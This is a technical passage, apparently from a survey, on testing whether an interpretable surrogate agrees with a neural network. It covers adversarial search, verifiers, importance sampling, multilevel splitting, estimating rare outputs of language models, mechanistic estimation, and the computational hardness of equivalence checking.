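These shares are the chances of finding an adversarial example around a single image that has one. A search around all 10,000 images would almost certainly find at least one, because so many images have them. The chance of finding any disagreement between a surrogate and its network likewise depends on how many separate disagreements exist. If a search has a 57% chance of finding each disagreement, independently of the others, it has about a 99% chance of finding at least one when there are five, but a 57% chance when there is one.

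### How far attacks fall short of the optimum

An attack can also find an adversarial example but miss one that changes the input less. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested for this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, using a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. They took ten images and tried to make the classifier label each one as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases. In each case, they ran a strong gradient-based attack and then used a verifier to search for the smallest change that would work.

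In the 38 cases where the verifier finished, the smallest change the attack found averaged 0.042 per pixel, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. If an image had exactly these values and the limit was 0.040, the attack would miss an adversarial example that existed within the limit. The error was larger than average in many cases, with the true minimum 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result.

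When the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly for other targets too. For one image of a 9, the best changes were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. The gradient initially led away from the best solution, and starting from random nearby points didn't help much. A small step towards the known solution did help, but taking that step requires knowing the solution. Restarts on such an image are therefore far from independent, so a long series of failures is weaker evidence than it appears.

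### Where exact answers run out

In 2017 the verifier that Carlini and colleagues used could handle networks of only a few hundred units. Verifiers now solve most cases on much larger image classifiers, but the cases they can't solve still limit what a comparison shows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on six such classifiers. The winning verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and ran out of time on 2,994, or 5%.

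One network classified 8,537 of 10,000 images correctly. Of these, the verifier proved that 6,028 had no adversarial example within the limit and ran out of time on 1,433 (14% of all the images), which leaves 1,076 that had one. Suppose an attack finds an adversarial example for all 1,076 and for none of the 1,433. Its detection power is 100% if none of the unsolved images is vulnerable, but only 43% if all of them are. Leaving out the unsolved images would give 100% either way, even though attacks may well be most likely to fail on those images.

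The verifier can also be wrong. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain that the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If two verifiers disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it. This rule can't catch a false proof when nobody finds a counterexample.

SoundnessBench can catch some of these false proofs, and it revealed errors in three well-known verifiers. Two of them relied on the same software package, which contained a wrong assumption about layers that average neighbouring values. On one network, both wrongly concluded that there were no adversarial examples in regions where Zhou and colleagues had planted them. The developers have since fixed the error. Mistakes like this inflate the estimate of s, because the tester removes from the count a real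 disagreement that the search missed.

Rounding causes a smaller problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed a condition by a tiny amount, so the organisers could in principle mark both a proof and a counterexample to the same claim as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn a proof only if it met the original conditions exactly in the organisers' own run of the network, which used a fixed software setup. Someone measuring s should also fix the software and rerun both models on each witness, especially when disagreements barely exceed the tolerance.

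### Failed searches that stronger ones overturned

Neither method works well for a large network whose real disagreements may look nothing like the planted ones. The remaining option is to check what happened after similar searches found no disagreements.

Searches for adversarial examples have often missed ones that existed. Researchers would propose a defence against such examples, attack it, find few and report that the network was robust. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many of these attacks had failed because the gradient was misleading. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that this study had found vulnerabilities in seven defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. By the time they wrote, more than half of the defences accepted there had been broken.

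A gradient can mislead an attacker. Suppose a network rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before doing anything else. A very small change to a pixel then almost never affects the output, so the gradient is zero at nearly every input and the attack stays where it started. The network may still be as easy to fool as before. An attacker can often get around this by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. Other defences cause similar problems by using activation functions that jump or by making gradients shrink almost to zero on the way back through the layers.

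*Adversarial training*, which trains a network on the adversarial examples that an attack finds, held up against the stronger attacks. Carlini and colleagues used their verifier to check 35 cases and found that adversarial training increased the average size of the smallest successful change from 0.039 to 0.165. No future attack can overturn that result for those cases. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues counted only adversarial training and its variants, out of hundreds of proposed empirical defences, as having held up over time.

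### Whether that record applies to surrogates

The record of overturned defences may overstate how often a search misses a surrogate's disagreements with the network. Designers built the defences to resist attack, and some defences obstructed the search without removing the adversarial examples. Most surrogates are not built to resist attack, but they can still obstruct a gradient-based search by accident, as decision trees do.

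The record may also be too optimistic, because it includes only failures that somebody later exposed. Researchers try to break well-known defences, but few run a second, stronger search on someone else's surrogate. A lack of overturned surrogate results would therefore be weak evidence that the original searches were good.

Even a perfect record of which passing surrogates match isn't enough to calculate s without knowing what share of all surrogates match. Suppose stronger searches later find disagreements in 60 of 100 surrogates that passed an earlier search, and the other 40 do match. The earlier search's detection power must have been 83% if 10% of all the surrogates it tested matched, but only 36% if 30% did.

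But a tester doesn't need s if their surrogate resembles those 100 surrogates and has passed the same search. The probability that it matches is then about 40%, which already reflects both the search and how common good surrogates are. The hard part is finding 100 comparable cases. A team that builds many surrogates of the same type could collect them by running a much stronger search on a random selection of those that passed the original one.

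### Why detection power falls after repairs

A search tends to find the easy disagreements first. Once the tester repairs them, any that remain are likely to be harder to find, so the same search has less power. Bertolino and Strigini describe this effect in debugging. Testability is an average over the faults that might be present, and debugging removes those most likely to show up in the tests.

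For example, suppose a surrogate has eight disagreements that a run finds with probability 50% each and two that it finds with probability 1% each, all independently. The chance that a run finds at least one of the ten is 99.6%. After the tester repairs the eight easy ones, the chance falls to 2%. A run that finds nothing would multiply the odds of a match by about 260 before the repairs, but by only 1.02 after them.

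A planted test from before the repairs won't show this drop, and neither will a new test with the same kind of plants, since the search is still just as good at finding those. The tester would do better to model new plants on the last few witnesses the search found, which took the most effort. Bertolino and Strigini recommend changing the distribution of test inputs after a round of debugging, to target the faults most likely to remain. For a surrogate, the tester could switch to a different search.

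The networks in SoundnessBench show how far detection power can fall. Zhou and colleagues planted errors in these networks and kept them throughout training, while correcting the other errors that PGD found. A much longer PGD run and AutoAttack later missed most of the planted errors.

The fall isn't inevitable, though. Carlini and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. On the 35 cases that the verifier solved for both, the attack's shortfall averaged 12% on the ordinary network and 11% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training made the network more robust without making the attack noticeably worse at finding the remaining adversarial examples. The network was very small, but the result suggests that a tester should measure s again after repairs instead of assuming a particular drop.

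### A search that comes with a proof of success

A search with a proven success rate would make these estimates unnecessary. *Contract And Conquer* proves that its method, which attacks a trained copy of the network, succeeds if certain assumptions hold. In each round, the method tests the attack's result on the network itself. If the network isn't fooled, the method adds that point to the copy's training data and looks for the next point nearby. Each step can be at most 99% as long as the one before.

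Eventually, two successive points are so close together that the copy must give them the same label. The proof assumes that the attack on the copy succeeds in every round, so the copy gives the second point, and therefore the first, a wrong label. The copy has learned to match the network at the first point, so the network also gives that point a wrong label, which makes it an adversarial example.

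Now suppose the network has no adversarial examples in the region. The copy learns the correct label at the first point and must give the same label to every point very close to it. The attack on the copy then can't find an adversarial example, which contradicts the assumption that the attack always succeeds. The proof therefore applies only if the network is vulnerable, and it can't help determine whether the network is vulnerable.

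If the attack on the copy fails, the tester again has to interpret a failed search without knowing s.

The number of rounds needed for the guarantee can also exceed the budget. It is the smallest k for which

0.99ᵏ × δ ≤ ε/γ,

where δ is the largest allowed change, ε measures how confidently the copy matches the network on its training points, and γ limits how fast the copy's output can change. The paper sets δ to 0.125. If ε were 0.1 and γ were 100, the guarantee would take 481 rounds. The experiments on ImageNet photographs allowed 500 queries to the network, of which 300 went into the copy's first training set. With at least one query per round, a search that failed after the remaining 200 would have stopped long before the guarantee applied.

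In those experiments, the method succeeded on all 100 test images for each network. By the zero-failure bound, this supports a success rate of at least 97% on similar images, at 95% confidence. But several rival attacks with no guarantee also succeeded on every image, so adversarial examples were evidently easy to find in these networks. Disagreements are much harder to find in a surrogate that has already been through several rounds of search and repair.

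## Search methods that still estimate a probability

Some methods search for disagreements, as an adversarial search does, while still providing the probability estimate of a random sample. They favour inputs likely to reveal a disagreement and record how strongly they favour them, so the tester can still estimate p.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws inputs from a second distribution, q, which makes suspected disagreements more likely than D does. A plain count of disagreements would then overstate p, so the tester weights each one by D(x)/q(x). If an input is 1,000 times as likely under q as under D, a disagreement there counts as a thousandth of a disagreement.

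To see why this works, let h(x) be 1 if *f* and *g* disagree on x and 0 if they agree. Then

p = Σ D(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [D(x)/q(x)] × h(x), summing over all x in X.

The last expression is the average of the weighted disagreements when x comes from q. The tester can therefore estimate p from n independent draws by

(1/n) Σ [D(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ), summing over i from 1 to n.

As long as q gives nonzero probability to every disagreement that can occur under D, this estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p.

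Version A of the 20-bit example shows how many draws this can save. Once the bit-by-bit search has found a witness, flipping each of its bits in turn shows that only the first 20 matter. The tester then draws strings in which each of those 20 bits matches the witness with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. A draw hits the full pattern with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, and each hit has a weight of (0.5/0.9)^20, or 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. In 1,000 draws the tester can expect about 122 hits, which would give an estimate of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, matching the true p. The typical error is about 8.5%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 145 million draws to be as precise.

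But suppose the models also disagree on a second pattern, the exact opposite of the first in all 20 bits. This doubles the true p. The aimed distribution produces the second pattern with probability 0.1^20, or 1 in 10^20, so practically every run will miss it and give half the true p. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because a hit on the second pattern would have a weight of about 95 trillion.

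### What an aimed search proves when it finds nothing

After n clean draws from q, the rule of three limits the probability of a disagreement under q to about 3/n. To turn this into a limit on p, let W be the largest value of D(x)/q(x) anywhere in X. D(x) is never more than W times q(x), so p is at most W times the probability of a disagreement under q. At 95% confidence, n clean draws therefore give

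p ≤ 3W/n, approximately.

The probabilities in D and in q both add up to 1, so D can't be smaller than q everywhere. W is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the two distributions are the same. So aiming the draws can't tighten the limit on p when no disagreement is found, although it can make a disagreement easier to find. For the aimed distribution in the 20-bit example, W is 95 trillion. After 3,000 draws without a disagreement, the formula would limit p to 95 billion, which is useless because a probability is never above 1.

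The tester can avoid this by drawing each input from D with probability one half and from the aimed distribution otherwise. Then q(x) is always at least half of D(x), so W is at most 2 and the limit is at most 6/n, twice the limit from sampling D alone. The mixture keeps most of the benefit of aiming. In the 20-bit example, 1,000 draws from it still produce about 61 hits, and the typical error of the estimate rises from 8.5% to about 12%. Drawing 90% of inputs from D lowers the limit to about 3.3/n.

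Aiming the search lowers the limit on p if the tester knows where *f* and *g* can't disagree. Suppose someone has proved that they agree everywhere outside a region that has a 1% probability under D. The tester can then draw every input from D restricted to that region. Each draw has a weight of 0.01, and the weights outside the region don't matter because *f* and *g* agree there. As a result, 3,000 draws without a disagreement limit p to 0.001% instead of 0.1%. A strong suspicion that *f* and *g* agree outside the region isn't enough, because the draws would miss any disagreement there and the limit might not hold.

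*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposes a method for estimating the probability that a network violates a robustness requirement. The method first uses abstract interpretation, which follows whole sets of inputs through the network at once, to compute a region that contains every violation. This region usually also contains many inputs that meet the requirement, so the method then uses importance sampling to estimate how much of the region violates it.

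### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling needs a good *q*, which may be hard to construct. *Multilevel splitting*, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951 for problems in particle physics, instead reaches a rare event through a chain of more common ones. It needs a score that measures how close an input is to a disagreement, such as the gap between *f* and *g* for numerical outputs.

In version A, the tester can read the number of matching bits from the output, so that number is a natural score. Suppose the tester sets levels at 14, 17, 19 and 20 matches.

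| Matching bits | Share of all strings | Share of strings at the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| At least 14 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| At least 17 | 0.13% | 2.2% |
| At least 19 | 0.0020% | 1.6% |
| All 20 | 0.000095% | 4.8% |

Multiplying the four shares in the last column gives p. Each share is large enough that a sample of 10,000 strings at each level would typically contain at least 150 that reach the next level.

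The hard part is getting a random sample of strings that have already reached a level. The tester starts with ordinary draws from D, throws away those below the first level and copies the rest until the sample is back to full size. Copies of the same string are identical, so the tester makes a series of small random changes to each one and undoes any change that takes it below the level. After enough changes, the copies should resemble independent draws from D restricted to that level. The tester then counts how many reach the next level and repeats the process.

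Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted this method to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). Their version sets each level during the run, usually so that 10% of the sample survives. They tested it on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 requirements that earlier researchers had checked by formal verification. The network could violate 172 of these, and the splitting method found a violation of every one. Random sampling found no violation for eight of the 172, even with 10 billion draws per requirement. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a typical random-sampling run about 3 minutes.

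Splitting still requires many runs of the network. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and made 1,000 random changes to each, which takes about 10 million runs per level. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion takes about nine levels, so splitting needs under 100 million runs to reach it. Random sampling would need 3 billion runs for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

The method depends on the score rising as inputs get closer to a disagreement. In version B, every string without the full pattern has the same score, so there are no intermediate levels and splitting has no advantage over random sampling. The random changes also have to spread the copies across each whole level. If the scores around a small region of disagreement are unremarkable, the early rounds may discard every input near it. Webb and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased if the sample at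 each level is perfectly random and the score varies continuously. In practice the samples are imperfect, and they found that letting more inputs survive each round made the estimates for rare events noticeably less accurate.

If there is no disagreement, the basic method never stops, because it keeps setting slightly higher levels. Webb and colleagues stop it and report a probability of zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. Unlike the zero-failure bound, this chain of estimates depends on the random changes having explored each level properly, so a reported zero doesn't mean that p is below 10⁻¹⁰⁹ with 95% confidence.

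### Rare outputs of language models

Text is harder to search this way than images or sensor readings, because words don't vary continuously. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top prediction on random text of a given kind, such as English words or fragments of Python code. A disagreement between *f* and *g* is a similar kind of event, since anyone can check for it by running the models on an input.

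The experiments used eight kinds of text and, for most combinations of text and model, 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, so random sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. *ITGIS* samples each input token independently, raising the probability of tokens that, according to the gradient, push the model towards the target. *MHIS* takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that score highly for the target, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

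The other two methods used *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't need to find an input that produces the target. A language model turns its input into a list of internal values, called activations, and computes its prediction from them. *QLD* collects activations from about 65,000 ordinary inputs and splits each input's activations into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part to make over 4 billion artificial sets of activations, and calculates the share that would produce the target. This works if the two parts are independent. *GLD*, a simpler method, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses the curve to calculate the probability that the gap closes.

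Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table shows the average score over the eight kinds of text.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
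| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and MHIS had the advantage on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But the errors were still large. A score of 1.48 is equivalent to underestimating every probability by a factor of 3.8. QLD improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, which suggests that its two parts are not independent.

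Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find at least one example. They describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit summary designed so that nobody can work backwards from it. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but we can easily estimate the probability that a random input has that hash as about 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. A surrogate could disagree with the network on inputs that are just as hard to find. Extrapolation might give a sensible estimate of the probability of disagreement, but only if the assumption of randomness is right for that model.

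### How the scoring changed the ranking

The score r − ln r − 1 is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester in practice doesn't know the true probabilities and so couldn't make this adjustment. They introduce a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

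They also fixed a bug in QLD, which improved its results, and added GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to a model's activations instead of its text. Activations vary continuously, so the method can make small changes to them and use the gap between the target's score and the next-best score to set its levels.

When the scoring treated underestimates and overestimates about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Importance sampling did much worse than before. On the four-layer model, for Python text ending in a colon, Wu and Hilton had scored MHIS at 1.17 and QLD at 2.44. On the new scale, MHIS scored 152, QLD 34 and GA-AMLS 11. Lower is better on both scales. The bug fix accounts for some of the change, but the main problem for importance sampling was its estimates of zero. An estimate of zero means that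 the search never found the target, so the tester again has to interpret a failed search.

QLD beat GA-AMLS when the score heavily penalised underestimates, because QLD tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a surrogate is safe to rely on may well prefer that kind of error. But QLD's overestimates grow as events get rarer, so they could also lead that person to reject good surrogates.

GA-AMLS draws activations from a fitted distribution, which may not match the real one, and some of those it finds may not correspond to any text. On random hexadecimal text, its estimates were sometimes far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit in the tails of the distribution. They say its estimates are diagnostic evidence, not certified limits. The measured probabilities used to check these estimates are also less exact for the rarest tokens. At a probability of 1 in a billion,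 4.3 billion random inputs contain only about four examples, so the measured probability has a standard error of about 48% of its value.

All these results come from models with at most four layers and random text in which each token is drawn independently. It is an open question whether the ranking would hold for large models and natural text.

### Estimating the chance of something new

A tester can also use the results so far to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new behavior. In *STADS*, Marcel Böhme borrows this idea from ecologists, who use a sample of rainforest insects to estimate how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. In software testing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species is what the program does with it, such as the execution path the program follows.

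The *Good–Turing estimate* of this chance is

(number of behaviours seen exactly once) / (number of inputs tested).

To see why, imagine removing one of the n inputs at random and treating it as the next one to arrive. Its behaviour would be new exactly when no other input in the sample shared it. If a million random inputs include 12 behaviours seen only once, the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about 12 in a million.

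This can also give an estimate for surrogates. If the tester classifies inputs so that any disagreement would count as a new behaviour, the chance that the next input is a disagreement is at most the chance that it shows a new behaviour. For instance, if the surrogate is a decision tree, the tester could record which leaf each input reaches and whether the network agrees with the tree on that input.

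But the Good–Turing formula gives an estimate, not an upper confidence limit. In the 20-bit example, a tester who records only the labels will see two behaviours, agreement on one label and agreement on the other. After 3,000 random strings, both will normally have appeared many times and no behaviour will have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though p isn't. Recording more detail makes a zero estimate less likely, but it also raises the estimate by counting harmless new behaviours as possible disagreements.

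The formula also assumes independent draws, so the adaptive bias of greybox fuzzers distorts its estimate. Suppose 50 behaviours have each appeared exactly once in a million inputs, and the fuzzer makes 1,000 variants of each of the 50 inputs that produced them. Most of those behaviours will soon appear again, so the estimate will fall towards zero. But the real chance of finding a new behaviour may be rising, because the fuzzer makes these variants to reach new behaviours more often than earlier inputs did.

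Böhme's evidence that this bias shrinks during a run comes from testing six programs with AFL, a widely used greybox fuzzer, for a total of 8.2 months of computing time. The estimate describes only the fuzzer's own next input, so *Assurances in Software Testing* limits the guarantee to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. Someone testing a surrogate would need a similar caveat, since others might later search with a better method.

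### Estimating probabilities from a network's structure

If a disagreement is too rare to sample and too well hidden for a search to find, the remaining option is to estimate its probability from the network's parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has made this its main project. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a program flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a flag is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes a few million samples, whereas observing a flag would take about 10¹⁸.

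The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC calls its central conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. Roughly, it says that for any type of network there is a method that estimates the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation, by reasoning from the network's structure. The method may use an explanation of the particular network, as long as the explanation isn't much longer than the network's list of parameters. In symbols, with time for about 1/ε² runs of the network, the squared error should be at most

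ε² × the variance of the network's output,

which is what random sampling achieves on average.

The explanation could just contain the average. To prevent this, ARC's full version splits the input into a context and a random part, and the method has to estimate the average for contexts chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. ARC has no formal definition of reasoning from structure, which it calls *mechanistic* estimation, but it gives an example of how this differs from sampling. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, and a rough analysis had given an average of 0. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would count those hundred inputs as 1 and keep its estimate at 0 for all other inputs until it had an explanation that covered them.

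Only matching the accuracy of random sampling wouldn't help with rare disagreements. If p is well below 1/N, a method that always estimates zero has a smaller average squared error than N random draws. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that this is possible for one kind of multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Their MLPs had random parameters, as networks do before training, and inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

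The method starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. The description consists of *cumulants*, which include the average of each unit's value, how pairs of units vary together, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The average at the last layer is the method's estimate of the network's average output. Keeping more terms makes this estimate more accurate but takes longer.

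For networks with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that their method can reach a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Random sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so their method is about n times faster when the network is wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n². The error is an average over random networks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that error for any particular network.

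They also tested the method on networks with 256 units per layer and the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions had roughly 1,000 times less squared error than random sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling does for the same amount of arithmetic, because nobody has yet optimised the code.

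The results for rare events are the most relevant to disagreements. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples take. That many random samples give a worse estimate than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. Their method's error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, about 2 in a million. The method still beat the others they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

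In another experiment, they trained one network to imitate another by minimizing a calculated average difference between the two outputs, without using random examples. The imitator had eight units per layer and the original had 16, so this is close to fitting a surrogate. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The original was a random network, so it had no learned behaviour to explain.

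### What remains for trained networks

Training is the main obstacle for this method. It works on random networks because their internal values are close to normally distributed, so a few low-order terms describe them well. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order terms much more important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to keep. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the network. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

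Even for random networks, Wu and colleagues don't know whether any such method can match sampling when the number of layers keeps growing, or when a narrow network requires ever greater precision. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, but for photographs or ordinary text, testers usually have only examples.

Wu and colleagues expect that handling a trained network, or one designed to mislead the estimate, will require a record of how its parameters were chosen. A tester given only the finished network and its surrogate would lack that record.

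## Why checking every input is computationally hard

A tester who can run both models on every input in X does not need statistics or search. This is feasible in the 20-bit example because its domain has only 2^40 strings. At a million strings per second, the check takes about 13 days and finds every disagreement in both version A and version B.

Each extra input bit doubles the time the check takes, so 60 bits would take about 36,500 years at the same speed. A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each has 256 possible levels, the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens.

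A huge domain doesn't by itself make checking hard, though. Suppose *f* and *g* are both linear, so that their difference is

b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + ... + aₙxₙ,

and each input number lies between 0 and 1. The difference is largest when every x with a positive coefficient is 1 and every other x is 0. For the image, about 3,000 additions find this maximum, even though the number of possible inputs is infinite. Two decision trees are also easy to compare if each question concerns a single input number. With 16 leaves each, there are 256 pairs of leaves, and a computer can quickly check whether any input reaches both leaves in a pair. The difficulty with neural networks is that nobody knows a shortcut like these that works for all of them.

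### Finding a disagreement and proving there is none

One input on which *f* and *g* give different outputs proves that they disagree, and checking it takes one run of each model. A proof that they agree on every input may exist, but nobody knows a form of proof that is always short enough to check quickly.

Complexity theorists describe this asymmetry with classes of yes-or-no problems. The class *P* contains the problems that some algorithm solves in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. *NP* contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question "Do *f* and *g* disagree somewhere?" is in NP because the witness serves as the certificate. *coNP* contains the problems for which every "no" has such a certificate, so "Do *f* and *g*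 agree everywhere?" is in coNP.

A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, but the question is still open. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) defines a problem as coNP-complete if the same problem with "yes" and "no" swapped is NP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm solves a coNP-complete problem unless P equals NP.

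Whether NP equals coNP is also an open question. If they differ, then in any proof system, some pairs of models agree on every input but have no short proof that they do.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

The standard example of an NP-complete problem is *3-SAT*. It asks whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables makes a formula true. The formula consists of m clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause joins three *literals* by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, the clause

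x₁ or not x₂ or x₃

fails only when x₁ and x₃ are false and x₂ is true.

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that each choice of values is a string of n bits. The following steps turn any such formula into a network *f*, using the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

1. Give the literal xᵢ the value xᵢ, and give "not xᵢ" the value 1 − xᵢ.
2. For each clause, whose literals have the values a, b and c, add a unit that computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 1 if all three literals are false and 0 otherwise. For the clause above, it simplifies to ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).
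3. Add up these units to get F, the number of clauses that fail, and output ReLU(1 − F).

The network *f* outputs 1 if every clause of the formula holds and 0 otherwise. Let the surrogate *g* output 0 on every input. Then *g* disagrees with *f* on exactly the strings that satisfy the formula, so a disagreement exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The network has m + 1 units, and a computer can construct it in about the time it takes to read the formula. A polynomial-time method for deciding whether a network and its surrogate disagree on any input would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time. So deciding whether a disagreement exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether the two models agree everywhere is coNP-complete.

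In this construction, the surrogate is as easy to read as a model can be. The network has one hidden layer and small integer weights, all of which the tester can see.

The 20-bit pattern is also a formula of this kind, with 20 clauses of one literal each. The output ReLU(1 − F) behaves as in version B, while the value 1 − F, just before the last ReLU, rises with every matching bit as in version A. Anyone who sees the weights can read the pattern from the clauses, because no two clauses share a variable. In a typical 3-SAT formula the clauses do share variables, so flipping a bit to satisfy one clause may make others false. A bit-by-bit search can then get stuck, even if it uses the value of F at every step.

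### Networks with real-valued inputs

The construction fails if the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Setting every input to ½ makes a + b + c equal to 1.5 in every clause, so the network counts no failures and outputs 1 even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, avoids this by using four units per clause, which together contribute

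⅔ [ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓).

When the inputs are bits, a satisfied clause contributes ⅓ and an unsatisfied clause contributes 0. When every input is ½, each clause contributes −⅙, which is less than it contributes for any choice of bits. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total. The largest total over all real inputs is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that a choice of bits can leave unsatisfied.

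Adding one more unit, so that the network outputs ReLU(total − (m − 1)/3), turns this into a comparison with the constant surrogate 0. The output has a maximum of ⅓ if the formula is satisfiable and is 0 everywhere if not. With a tolerance of 0.1, the network and the surrogate again disagree on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) that it is NP-complete to decide whether two ReLU networks differ by ε or more on some input. Deciding whether they differ by less than ε on every input is therefore coNP-complete. The proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a network's output can meet a list of linear conditions. They use that network as the first model and build the second by adding an encoding of the conditions to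 a copy of it. The two models then differ by ε or more on some input exactly when the original network's output can meet the conditions.

A real-valued witness might need infinitely many digits, so the certificate can instead list which ReLU units are switched on. Once those are fixed, both networks are linear, and linear programming finds the largest difference in any one output in polynomial time.

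Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that finding an input to which two ReLU networks give different top labels is also NP-complete. Ties don't count as disagreements, so the second network must score some other label strictly higher than the first network's choice. They therefore first had to show that the problem for one network stays NP-complete when all its conditions are strict inequalities.

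Shrinking the domain doesn't remove the difficulty either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved that checking a network's output is coNP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in coNP) even with two layers and a single output. Their result holds for any domain that contains an open region, such as a tiny ball around one image.

Even a rough estimate of the worst-case disagreement is hard to compute. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard. The clause network's maximum, for example, is either ⅓ or 0, so an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of 1,000 would still have to distinguish these two cases.

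### How the difficulty grows with dimension and depth

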